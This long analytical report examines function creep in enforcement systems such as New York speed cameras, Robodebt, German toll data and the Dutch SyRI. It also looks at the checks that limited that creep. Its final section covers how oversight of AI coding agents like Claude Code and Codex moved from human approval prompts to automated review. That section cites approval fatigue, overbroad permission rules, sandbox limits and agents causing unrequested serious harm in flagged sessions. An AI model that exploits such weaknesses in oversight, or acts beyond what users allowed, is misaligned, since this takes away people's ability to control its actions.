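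Volokh also describes how evasion can lead to expansion. When people get around a modest rule, its supporters propose a stricter one and gain votes from people who disliked the original rule but dislike open defiance more. Italy's extension of blocking to VPN and DNS companies fits this pattern, as does the New York transportation department's suggestion to pool photographs to catch drivers with fake plates. Low cost doesn't explain the Italian extension, which imposed new costs on companies that resisted it.

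### Counting detections

Officials can count detections as they happen, but they usually learn of errors only when someone complains or investigates. Italy's regulator reports how many domains it has blocked, but outside researchers had to work out how many of those blocks were wrong. Flock cites crimes solved with its cameras, but nobody has a comparable total for improper searches.

Volokh describes an "erroneous evaluation" slope, in which people credit a policy with an improvement it did not cause, or overlook its drawbacks, and so support a bigger version. The risk is greater when the benefits are easier to measure than the drawbacks, and when the people who evaluate the policy are the ones who wanted it. Dahl's doctoral thesis, *DNA* (2009), similarly found that persuasive but faulty statistics showing impressive effects played an important role in early decisions about video surveillance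 and DNA databases in Norway.

Measuring errors doesn't guarantee restraint. The Australian department went ahead with Robodebt despite its own evidence against averaging.

The same bias can also make a policy shrink. Volokh notes that people will underrate a policy if its harm is more visible than its benefit. Red light cameras fit this description. Drivers remember a ticket or a rear-end collision, but nobody knows which people would have died in a side-on crash without the cameras.

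As New York's speed camera programme grew, its effects were measured much better than those of most of the other systems, and the city published figures on errors as well as benefits. By the time the legislature allowed 750 zones, the city had more than four years of results. Evidence was not enough by itself, since the legislature had let the programme lapse in 2018. But when political control changed, supporters could give good reasons for expanding it.

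### Revenue and savings

If governments install cameras to raise revenue, they should close them when drivers comply and revenue falls. The number of communities with red light cameras fell by 190 between 2012 and 2025, despite evidence that the cameras saved lives. Revenue therefore explains some of the decline as well as some of the growth. It can't explain every closure, because voters and state legislatures ended programmes that may still have been profitable. Nassau County repealed its speed cameras even though this left a $30 million gap in its budget.

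New York kept its ticket income up by adding cameras. Twenty cameras that each issued about 120 tickets a day would produce 2,400 tickets, while 2,400 cameras that each issued seven would produce nearly 17,000. Total income could thus rise about sevenfold while the number of tickets per camera fell by 94 percent. This result is consistent with a revenue motive, but a desire for safer streets would also have led the city to add cameras.

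The speed limiter law is more informative about the city's motives. A vehicle with 16 tickets in a year brings in $800 if the owner pays, yet the city proposed a device that would stop the drivers who bring in the most fines from speeding. It had first asked to raise their fines, so it did care about money, but if revenue had been its only aim, it would have let them keep speeding.

In Australia, forecast savings drove the expansion of Robodebt more than actual income did. The government budgeted for billions in savings, but the scheme lost money. A savings target can therefore drive an expansion for years before anyone compares it with the result. Revenue explains little about why SAVE or the hashing of terrorist videos expanded.

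### Vendors and emergencies

A vendor can give thousands of customers a new power at once by adding a feature to its software. Flock did this with its national search, which it gave to police forces whose councils had voted only on a few local cameras. Other companies have opposed expansion or had little influence over it. BT and Cloudflare fought wider blocking in court, and New York's camera supplier gets no share of the fines. Government departments expanded Robodebt and SAVE.

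In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave emergencies a central place in explaining why the US government grew so much in the twentieth century. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) summarises his argument as one about crises, ideology and the constraints on government. In his account, the public wants quick action in a war or depression, so the government takes on new powers. It gives up only some of them afterwards, partly because agencies and beneficiaries defend them and partly because the crisis has changed what people think a government should do. This process is called a ratchet because governments extend authority more easily than they withdraw it.

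Higgs's theory predicts a sudden jump, a partial retreat, and then a level above the old trend. Small steps in quiet years, such as New York's extra zones, need another explanation. Higgs did not claim that crises cause all growth in government.

The evidence from public spending is mixed. *Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* found that in OECD countries between 1975 and 1998, spending rose as a share of the economy during recessions and fell back only partly in expansions. But in a 2014 exchange on the economics site Econlib, Bryan Caplan quoted Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden had stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Caplan replied that Sweden's government had grown by 25 percentage points of national income during the Second World War, against 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that the wartime rise had not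 moved Sweden off its long-run trend.

The evidence from enforcement systems is similarly mixed. The Christchurch attack led technology companies to widen their database of terrorist material, and two years later they announced plans to widen it again. Bank of America adopted its fraud filter during the surge in pandemic claims but stopped relying on it within nine months. Expansions can also be reversed. *Was this an ending?*, by Skinner and Wienroth, describes Britain's destruction of about 7.75 million DNA samples linked to its police database, which a minister reported in December 2012.

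Hall and Yonk discuss two extensions of the theory. In one, several crises together push a government further than any of them would alone, as may have happened in Sweden after the 2001, Madrid and London attacks. In the other, rival states each treat the other's expansion as a crisis, so neither has much chance to scale back. Italy is in a similar contest with pirates, who respond to each block by moving to new addresses.

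### Who pays for mistakes

Higgs also argued that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. If a government drafts soldiers at low pay, the soldiers bear a cost that never appears in its budget. A wrongful fraud freeze hides the customer's losses in the same way, since late fees or an eviction don't appear in the bank's accounts.

Piracy Shield's block on Google Drive lasted only hours, while small websites stayed blocked for months, probably because their owners found it harder to get the regulator's attention. Bank of America likewise made exceptions for hardship complaints that reached its executives through politicians, lawyers or journalists.

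Drivers in Nassau County had more power as voters than the people Robodebt targeted, and the county's camera programme lasted less than a year. Those targeted by Robodebt were fewer and poorer, and many didn't know why the government said they owed money.

When mistakes affect people with little power, the main effect is probably that a harmful expansion lasts longer. Their lack of power doesn't start the expansion. Unemployed Californians had little influence over Bank of America before the pandemic too, but the bank introduced its filter only when it had more claims than its staff could investigate. Freezes have also affected diamond firms in Surat, not only the poor.

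### Why small steps met little resistance

Volokh's simplest explanation is inattention. People have limited time for politics, so they ignore a small change or defer to institutions they usually trust. Journalists are also less interested in the sixth step of a sequence than in the first.

Hartzog and other privacy scholars consider habit more important. They argue that US privacy law ignores small losses of privacy that carry little immediate risk, such as those from doorbell cameras, and that people get used to these losses. Because the law often judges an intrusion by what people expect, each loss that becomes normal makes the next one easier to accept.

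If a system expanded because people weren't paying attention, they should object when they find out how far it has grown, whereas people who have got used to being watched should mostly accept it. Santa Cruz cancelled its plate readers after learning that outside agencies had searched its records, and Pflugerville covered its cameras after a similar discovery. Inattention therefore seems the better explanation for plate readers, although cities that discovered the sharing and accepted it would have attracted less news coverage.

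Laws can also change people's minds. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh argues that people may infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. A bigger programme may also come to look like a compromise when an even bigger one is an option. In an experiment Volokh cites, half of the participants thought a mid-range camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive model, the mid-range camera beat the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

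Dahl and Sætnan focus on the people who use a system. According to Bøge and Lauritsen, they attribute creep to creative users, technologies open to more than one interpretation, and moral views that shift once a technology is in place. If they are right, new uses should appear in daily work before anyone in authority approves them. The Danish burglary cases fit this pattern. Police in Copenhagen then extended the method by collecting cigarette butts and bottles during raids on cannabis markets to connect dealers with the stalls they had abandoned. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2020-2372-A* (2020), a drink-driver contesting DNA registration cited an earlier ruling that had let a police DNA profile be used in a paternity case. The school residency searches in Georgia also came from users, whereas ministers and legislators directed the growth of Robodebt and New York's cameras.

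Naarttijärvi, writing on Verfassungsblog, describes a "safeguard rollback", in which lawmakers accept a power because it has strict limits and later loosen those limits because they make the power less effective. Sweden's 2007 law on preventive surveillance required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found this test hard to meet, partly because evidence that strong would usually justify an ordinary criminal investigation. In 2015 Sweden changed the test to a "significant risk", and set an even lower one for people linked to organisations that posed such a risk.

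Of these theories, Naarttijärvi's best explains why human review weakened in several systems whose purpose stayed the same. Bank of America and the Australian government gave up investigating because it limited the number of cases they could handle. New York likewise gave up its restriction on camera hours, but it kept its $50 fine and its limits on using the photographs.

### Creep or policy learning?

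Much of what critics call creep may be ordinary policy learning. A government that tries a power on a small scale, finds that it works and extends it is acting sensibly, and a pilot that could never grow would have little point. Volokh accepts that a limited programme can teach a government how to run a larger one. Volokh defines a slippery slope from the position of someone who opposes the later step, so a voter who wants the larger programme can see the same sequence as progress.

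Norway considerably expanded its DNA database in 2008, and Dahl and Sætnan used the database the next year as their main case of function creep. Dahl and Heidi Mork Lomell evaluated the reform in 2013. According to *Nye DNA-metoder i politiet* (2018), by Norway's biotechnology advisory board, Bioteknologirådet, Dahl and Lomell found several shortcomings but concluded that DNA had strengthened legal protection by helping police solve cases, drop fewer of them and clear innocent suspects. They also thought the police could make more and better use of DNA.

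In judging whether an expansion was justified, it helps to know whether those who approved the new power had evidence about that power, not just the earlier one, and whether the people it affected could contest it. Whether lawmakers debated the expansion as a whole is not enough to settle the question.

| Expansion | Evidence about the new power | Chance to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 750 zones | Results from up to 140 zones | A hearing on each ticket |
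| New York, all hours | Speeds the cameras had recorded at night | A hearing on each ticket |
| New York, speed limiters | Mainly results from the city's own vehicles | A challenge to the order, but not to tickets already final |
| Plate searches for school residency | No published evidence | No hearing before a search |
| Bank of America's filter | No published error rate | Long phone queues, and letters that didn't mention the freeze |
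| Robodebt | Evidence that averaging gave wrong amounts | Appeals that corrected one debt at a time |
| SAVE's new searches | Internal warnings about inaccurate data | Proof of citizenship from each voter, and public comments only after the launch |

New York's additional zones and longer hours do well on both questions, although they were among the largest expansions in the table. The limiter law does less well, and Robodebt fails badly.

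Officials can't have evidence about a power nobody has used, though New York partly avoided this problem with its night-time speed records. Volokh suggests that people who fear a later expansion should ask for a sound evaluation system while the first law is still under debate, when they have more bargaining power.

Evidence that a use is effective also does not settle whether it is acceptable. Even if a school district proved that plate searches catch parents who lie about their address, families could still reasonably object to a school using police records of their journeys, and a better estimate of how many parents lie would not resolve that objection.

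## What checked the expansions

Evidence against an expansion stopped it only when someone with the power to act paid attention. Australian officials knew that averaging produced wrong debts and went ahead anyway. The checks that worked can be compared by whether they came before or after serious harm, how long they took, and whether they reversed the expansion or only slowed it.

### A ban on other uses: German lorry tolls

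Germany charges lorries for using its main roads. The toll system records each lorry's number plate, which stretches it used, and when. Inspectors can also record a photograph and the driver's name. Police could use these records to reconstruct a driver's movements.

The original law of 2002 allowed the data to be used only for tolls. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a research paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages for members of parliament, describes how a local court read this limit narrowly in August 2003 and ordered the seizure of the data of a stolen lorry fitted with a toll device. The federal data protection commissioner asked for a clarification. In 2004 parliament added a sentence that prohibits anyone from passing on, using or seizing the data under any other law.

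The following year, prosecutors could not use toll data to investigate a driver who had used a lorry to kill someone. The research paper concluded that parliament had intended this result and that the ban might be unconstitutional if toll records were the only way to solve a murder, but it found no sign that they were in this case. The interior minister wanted to lift the ban, and his ministry worked on a bill to do so. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system only because of this restriction.

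The idea of giving security agencies access to toll data kept coming back. Interior Minister Hans-Peter Friedrich asked for it during coalition talks in November 2013, according to *Union sehnt sich nach Schnüffelstaat* (2013), a statement from the liberal FDP, which opposed it. A year later, the transport minister promised that police would "under no circumstances" get data from a planned toll on cars, though a question in the Bundestag, the German parliament, contrasted this with the position of the head of the Federal Criminal Police Office. In 2017 the justice ministers of the German states discussed using toll data in prosecutions and disagreed, according to another FDP statement, *Mautdaten*.

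None of these attempts changed the law. Parliament made its first exception in 2021, for the federal haulage office rather than the police. EU rules limit how many domestic deliveries a foreign haulier may make after bringing in a load, so an inspector who suspects a breach needs to know when the lorry entered the country. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) contains the wording, which let the office look up the first toll section a lorry had used after entering Germany and the last before leaving when it suspected a breach. The exception ran until December 31, 2025. The same bill added traffic management to the statistical uses the law already allowed, with no end date.

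The haulage office imposed about 2,200 fines worth €3.8 million in 2022, according to a later question in the Deutscher Bundestag, but those totals don't show how many depended on toll data. In August 2025 the hauliers' association BGL lobbied for the use of toll data in these checks, according to Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026). The amendment that followed, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), did not extend the exception or lift the ban, so the exception appears to have lapsed. Toll Collect, which runs the system, still tells customers in *Data protection* that the law strictly prohibits passing data to third parties.

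The ban on police use has therefore lasted for more than 20 years, even though Germany has extended the toll to smaller lorries and more roads. It has been more effective than California's restrictions on sharing plate records, probably because one company holds the toll data and would have to break the law openly to hand it over. In California, hundreds of police forces each control their own settings, and some did not know what they were sharing.

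Police still tracked vehicles by other means despite the ban. In 2013 they were looking for a driver who had been shooting at other vehicles on motorways. They set up covert plate readers on seven stretches of motorway, according to a question in the German Bundestag. The readers monitored everyone who drove past, but only for one investigation, and they did not give police a permanent record of all lorry traffic.

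### Britain's checks on benefit accounts

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025, also sets limits in advance, but ministers can move some of them without a new act. It lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify. One sign could be savings of more than £16,000, since people with that much generally can't claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The bank reports the account but may not pass on details of what the holder has bought.

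A bank's report does not prove fraud, since some money, such as certain compensation payments, doesn't count towards the savings limit. DWP has to investigate before it stops a benefit. If banks checked ten million accounts and wrongly reported 1 percent of them, staff would have to clear 100,000 innocent people. Bank of America gave up investigating under similar pressure.

Like New York's speed limiter proposal, the plan for benefit checks shrank before it became law. An earlier government's bill would have reached State Pension accounts too, but it fell when the prime minister called the 2024 election. The checks that became law cover Universal Credit, Pension Credit for poorer pensioners, and Employment and Support Allowance for people whose illness or disability limits their work. Ministers can add other benefits by regulation if both houses of Parliament approve, but they can't add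 the State Pension.

Parliament can't amend such regulations and very rarely rejects them, so requiring them is a weaker check than requiring a new act. Members voting on a fourth benefit will also probably compare it with the three already covered, rather than ask whether banks should search customers' accounts for the state at all.

The act requires an independent person to review the use of the power every year and report to Parliament. Whether that helps will depend on what DWP shows the reviewer. In Australia, officials misled the Ombudsman who examined Robodebt. The government planned to start with a small number of banks and phase in the checks over several years, so it is too early to judge the safeguards by their results.

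### Why sunset clauses often lead to renewal

New York State's legislature has renewed New York City's speed camera programme three times, in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The first two renewals also gave the city more zones or longer hours. When the programme lapsed in 2018, the governor restored it within weeks.

An end date favours renewal, partly because legislators who refuse to renew a power lose all of it, including the parts most people support, and may be blamed for whatever happens next. By the time of the vote, the agency also has staff, equipment and years of results, many of which it collected itself. Because the renewal bill has to pass by a certain date, the agency can conveniently add its other requests to it. In 2019 the choice was effectively between 750 zones and an uncertain future for the existing 140, and nobody was proposing to go back to 20.

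Opponents still won some concessions from the forced debate. The 2019 law required warning signs and annual reports, and in 2022 the legislature refused to give the city permanent control. Without an end date, the city would have had less reason to accept conditions. Britain's copyright blocking orders had no end date, and film studios could add new addresses for years without returning to court. SAVE has no end date either, and DHS expanded it in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

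The German exception for hauliers apparently ended on time, and the way its supporters justified it may explain why. In SPD-Fraktion's *Erfolg im Kampf gegen Sozialdumping und unfairen Wettbewerb auf der Straße* (2021), the Social Democrats, who had pushed for the exception, called it necessary only until smart tachographs made roadside checks equally effective. They expected that to happen in January 2026. A tachograph records a lorry driver's hours, and the newer ones also record border crossings. Anyone who wanted to keep the exception had to explain why the tachographs were not enough. Parliament doesn't seem to have overlooked the expiry date, because the 2025 amendment extended a toll exemption for emission-free lorries, due to expire the same day, until June 2031.

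New York's legislature attached no comparable condition to its end dates. It never specified a result that would make the cameras unnecessary, so the city could cite good results as a reason for more cameras. One German exception is not much evidence, but it suggests that an end date works better when lawmakers say in advance what should replace the power.

### Court rulings and SyRI

Numerical caps take effect before anyone is harmed, but in New York the cap on zones only slowed growth. Courts can end a system, though they usually take years.

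The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) looked for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A 2014 law let agencies combine records on work, benefits, taxes, debts, housing and other matters. The system replaced names with codes, compared the combined records with a risk model and flagged people as worth investigating. Authorities could keep someone in a register of risk reports for up to two years. They used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

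Civil liberties groups and others sued in 2018, and the District Court of The Hague ruled for them on February 5, 2020. The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do so. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion.

The court found that the law did not strike this balance, mainly because nobody outside the government could check the system. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. The law also did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so people had little chance to defend themselves. Because of the secrecy, the judges could not rule out that the model discriminated against poor people or immigrants. They held that the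 law had no binding effect.

The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had falsely accused a particular person. The court could therefore act before anyone had established harm on the scale of Robodebt, where people had to receive a debt before they could sue. The ruling still came six years after the law.

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the court had banned only this law's version of risk scoring. In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had continued to use a modified form of the method in some neighbourhoods. Parliament meanwhile worked on a broader law that lets certain partnerships of public bodies, sometimes including private ones, pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics called it "Super SyRI". It took effect in 2025 with more safeguards than the 2014 law, including rules for automated analysis. The judgment raised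 the standard for the next system, but data sharing between Dutch agencies continued to grow.

Other rulings have been less final. The Supreme Court let the expanded SAVE resume three months after a judge set it aside. American judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search license plate records.

### Appeals, audits and inquiries

An appeal can correct a mistake without changing the rule that caused it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunals corrected individual debts, but the scheme stopped only when a court case threatened the basis for all of them.

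Inquiries can look at the whole system, but the large ones in these cases came late. The Royal Commission reported three years after Robodebt closed. Michigan had been collecting penalties for years before its review reversed about 44,000 fraud findings. The review still helped the people who got refunds, and it produced an error rate that no set of individual appeals could have shown.

Smaller audits can work faster. Henrico County, Virginia, found and ended unlawful access to its plate readers within about a year of the new state law. An audit can also prolong a harmful system if the auditor depends on the agency for information. In Australia, for example, ministers used the Ombudsman's first report to defend Robodebt for two years.

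### Cancelled contracts and lost funding

Local politicians have often acted faster than courts. Nassau County repealed its speed cameras within six months of approving them, and Santa Cruz dropped its plate readers in less than two years. These decisions, usually made after misuse or public anger, fully reversed the expansion locally but did little to stop it elsewhere, and Flock gained more customers than it lost.

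Loss of funding is a poor check because a system's finances have little to do with the harm it does. It gives towns a reason to close the red light cameras that deter drivers best, since those cameras bring in less money from fines, and it did not stop Robodebt, which cost more than it saved.

### The cost of stopping a useful system

IIHS estimated that 14 cities had 63 more deaths at junctions with traffic lights after they turned off their red light cameras. New York took a similar risk in 2018. A year without the speed cameras the city added in 2022 could mean about 150 more injuries and deaths on those roads alone. That figure is based on the city's comparison with nearby stretches of road and assumes that drivers would return to their old habits at once.

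The German ban also has a drawback, because police might need toll records to solve a serious crime. That harm is harder to estimate, since nobody can tell which unsolved cases police would have solved with the records. Ending SyRI probably did less harm, because there was little evidence that it caught much fraud.

A narrower check can preserve more of the benefit. When Indian courts reduce a freeze to the disputed sum, the police still hold the suspected money and the owner can use the rest. But narrowing a system does not always satisfy its opponents. Flagstaff limited who could search its plate records and how long it kept them, and its residents still wanted the cameras removed.

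### Ranking the checks

The table ranks the checks by how well these cases support using them to limit harmful growth. Checks that acted early or ended a whole scheme rank above those that corrected single mistakes.

| Rank | Check | Before or after harm | Time taken | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specific bans on other uses | Before | Immediate | Held in Germany and for New York's photographs, but failed in California where nobody checked |
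| 2 | Court rulings on a whole scheme | Usually after | About one to six years | Ended Robodebt and SyRI, but only interrupted SAVE |
| 3 | Repeals and cancelled contracts | Usually after | Months to a few years | Reversed growth locally |
| 4 | Sunset clauses | Either | Usually two to five years | Mostly renewal, with one apparent ending |
| 5 | Numerical caps | Before | Immediate | Slowed growth |
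| 6 | Audits and inquiries | Usually after | Months to years | Exposed errors and led to refunds, but rarely stopped a system |
| 7 | Individual appeals | After | Varied | Corrected one case at a time |
| 8 | Loss of funding | Unrelated to harm | Unclear | Probably closed some useful systems |

Most rows rest on two or three cases, and changing one could reorder the list. If Germany had extended its exception for hauliers, sunset clauses would have no clear success and might rank below caps. The checks also worked together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The lawsuit that ended Robodebt came after years of press coverage and tribunal decisions, and Santa Cruz acted after an audit of its data sharing. What courts will review also differs by country. A Dutch court could review a law in the abstract, which many American courts would not do. The ranking is a set of guesses to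 test on other cases, and it can't give the probability that any one check will work.

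## How the permissions of AI agents widened in 2025 and 2026

Legislatures, courts and government agencies set the limits on most of these enforcement systems. With an AI agent, the user sets many of the limits by approving single actions or whole classes of actions, and the company that makes the agent chooses the default settings. In 2025 and 2026, both users and companies gave agents wider permissions.

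The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer. Most of the evidence about its permissions comes from Anthropic, which has unusually detailed data but also sells the product.

### From approval prompts to automated review

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before every file edit and command. A programmer couldn't give it a long task and leave, because it would soon stop and wait for an answer. Users could avoid the prompts by turning off the permission checks, but Anthropic put "dangerously" in the name of that option.

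In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which software instead of the user reviews the agent's actions and blocks the ones it classifies as risky. Less than five months later, automated review was the default on several plans.

| Date | Change to Claude Code | Who got automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | Approval prompts by default, with optional exceptions | Nobody |
| March 24, 2026 | Automated review as a preview | Team customers who turned it on |
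| July 10, 2026 | General release | Any user who turned it on |
| August 14, 2026 | New default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Users on those plans who had not set another default |
| By early December 2026 | New default in the terminal and the VS Code editor, whatever the plan | Users of the latest versions, unless they or an administrator had chosen otherwise |

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the August change took effect on the planned date. Anthropic did not yet apply it to customers on the Enterprise plan or those using Claude Code through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review it. On October 22, Anthropic announced that automated review would also become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

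According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, version 2.1.283 of Claude Code removed the remaining distinction between plans. Users can still switch to manual approval, which is still named "default" in the settings file.

### Exceptions that users made

Many users had stopped approving each action long before Anthropic changed the default. Claude Code lets users write rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule in June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

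Many of these rules were much broader than they looked. Someone tired of approving the same Python script might allow every command that begins with "python". But a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, so the rule allows almost anything. Anthropic found that 43 percent had a rule of this kind and another 5 percent allowed every command, but it did not specify whether these were shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. The share of active users who let the agent run almost any command was therefore either about 48 percent or about 24 percent.

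This is mission creep on a small scale. The user compares the new rule with the last few prompts rather than with the permission they first gave. They may never realise how much the rule allows.

Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Over time, 62 percent of users either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

### How experience changed supervision

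Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the agent never stopped for permission. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

Anthropic attributes the rise to a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that some people may have been adjusting the settings to suit them. The study included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it came out had averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may also have had less patience for permission prompts from the start.

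Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. More frequent interruption is consistent with less step-by-step approval, because someone who approves each command before it runs has little reason to interrupt.

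People watching an agent most often interrupted it to give it missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically that an action looked dangerous. An interruption can save an hour of misdirected work, but it usually comes too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

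The agent also worked alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that users gave the agent more freedom partly because they had got used to it, not only because it had become more capable.

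Some of that trust was probably justified. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A programmer who gives an agent more freedom after seeing it succeed acts much like a legislature that extends a successful pilot program.

### Approval fatigue

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

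An approval rate alone can't establish that. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads them all carefully will also approve 97 percent. YouTube's low dispute rate was ambiguous for a similar reason.

Anthropic also compared the prompts with plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans, which shows they are willing to refuse the agent when they have a reason to read what it proposes. But people often reject a plan because they would rather build the software another way, so the two rejection rates measure different things.

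A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

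The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while automated review stopped 937 (89 percent). The published totals are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Automated review blocked the command | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the software would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent. That is only six more than the software alone would have stopped, and it would have brought back every prompt.

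Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the command appeared at a random point, the group that got past 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for much of the drop.

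Two weaknesses affect the whole study. The company that ran it was about to change the default and had an interest in showing that the change was safe. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and programmers may look harder at a command that could erase a month of their own work. They might therefore do considerably better than 13.6 percent, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match the software on these commands.

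The test also favoured the software because the danger was clear from the commands alone. A person may do better when the danger depends on something only they know, such as the fact that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The published results also did not include how often automated review blocked harmless commands in the test. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had at least one block, but it is impossible to judge how much useful work the software prevents without knowing how many of those blocks were mistakes.

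Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the systems flagged sessions with automated review 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones, serious harm would have been equally common in the two groups overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work.

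### Who lost a check and who gained one

Programmers who had read every prompt carefully lost a safeguard if they accepted the new default. Those who had approved every prompt without reading it lost almost nothing, and the software would now stop some of the commands they used to approve.

People with very broad exceptions also gained a check, because auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run almost anything until the user leaves that mode. The change did less for people who had chosen "no checks" as their default. Anthropic left that setting in place, although it might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

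The agent's authority therefore grew on the axis of human review for careful users and stayed much the same for those who had already stopped checking. Some users gained an automated check where there had been none, but the six axes do not measure this change.

Anthropic made the change more openly than most of the organisations behind the enforcement systems. It announced the new default a week ahead, published its evidence and compared automated review with the manual approval it was replacing. Five months earlier, *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced the feature as a safer alternative to having no checks, rather than to manual approval, and had recommended using it in isolated environments, where an agent can do little damage. By August the feature was the default for ordinary work.

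Like Sweden's lawmakers, Anthropic introduced a new power with a limit and later loosened the limit. But Anthropic first tested the software and improved it in response. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested automated review with artificial attacks, and the share of attacks that the review missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after the improvements.

Anthropic made the change partly for safety and partly so that its agent could work for hours without stopping. It reported that business customers who adopted automated review completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), though those customers may have been more productive anyway. Still, companies have a strong reason to remove permission prompts even if the prompts don't reduce safety.

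### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, started with different permissions. It normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit files and run routine commands without asking. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox, for example to use the internet. An agent whose default is manual approval can therefore still do most of its work unsupervised.

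*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI added automated review as an option in April 2026. In an example from the company's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. With automated review, it stopped to ask a person only three times. Across OpenAI's sessions overall, stops for human approval became about 200 times less frequent.

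OpenAI's staff had been making the same kind of exceptions as Claude Code's users. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of them allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, though staff at a leading AI company should have understood the risk better than most. By the end of April, automated review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

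The company kept other limits in place. In May, OpenAI (2026) described an internal setup in which staff could approve an action once or for the rest of a session, but could not override certain administrators' restrictions, including one that required Codex to stay in a sandbox.

OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to change the default for the public. In September 2026 its user guide, which includes the Chinese page *权限* ("Permissions"), still recommended starting with manual approval for most tasks. Desktop app users had to enable automated review or full access in the settings before they could select it.

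OpenAI tightened some of Codex's permissions and loosened others. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that in August OpenAI removed an option called "full-auto" from the command-line version. It also retired a stricter policy that had asked the user about every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox, which left cautious users with fewer prompts.

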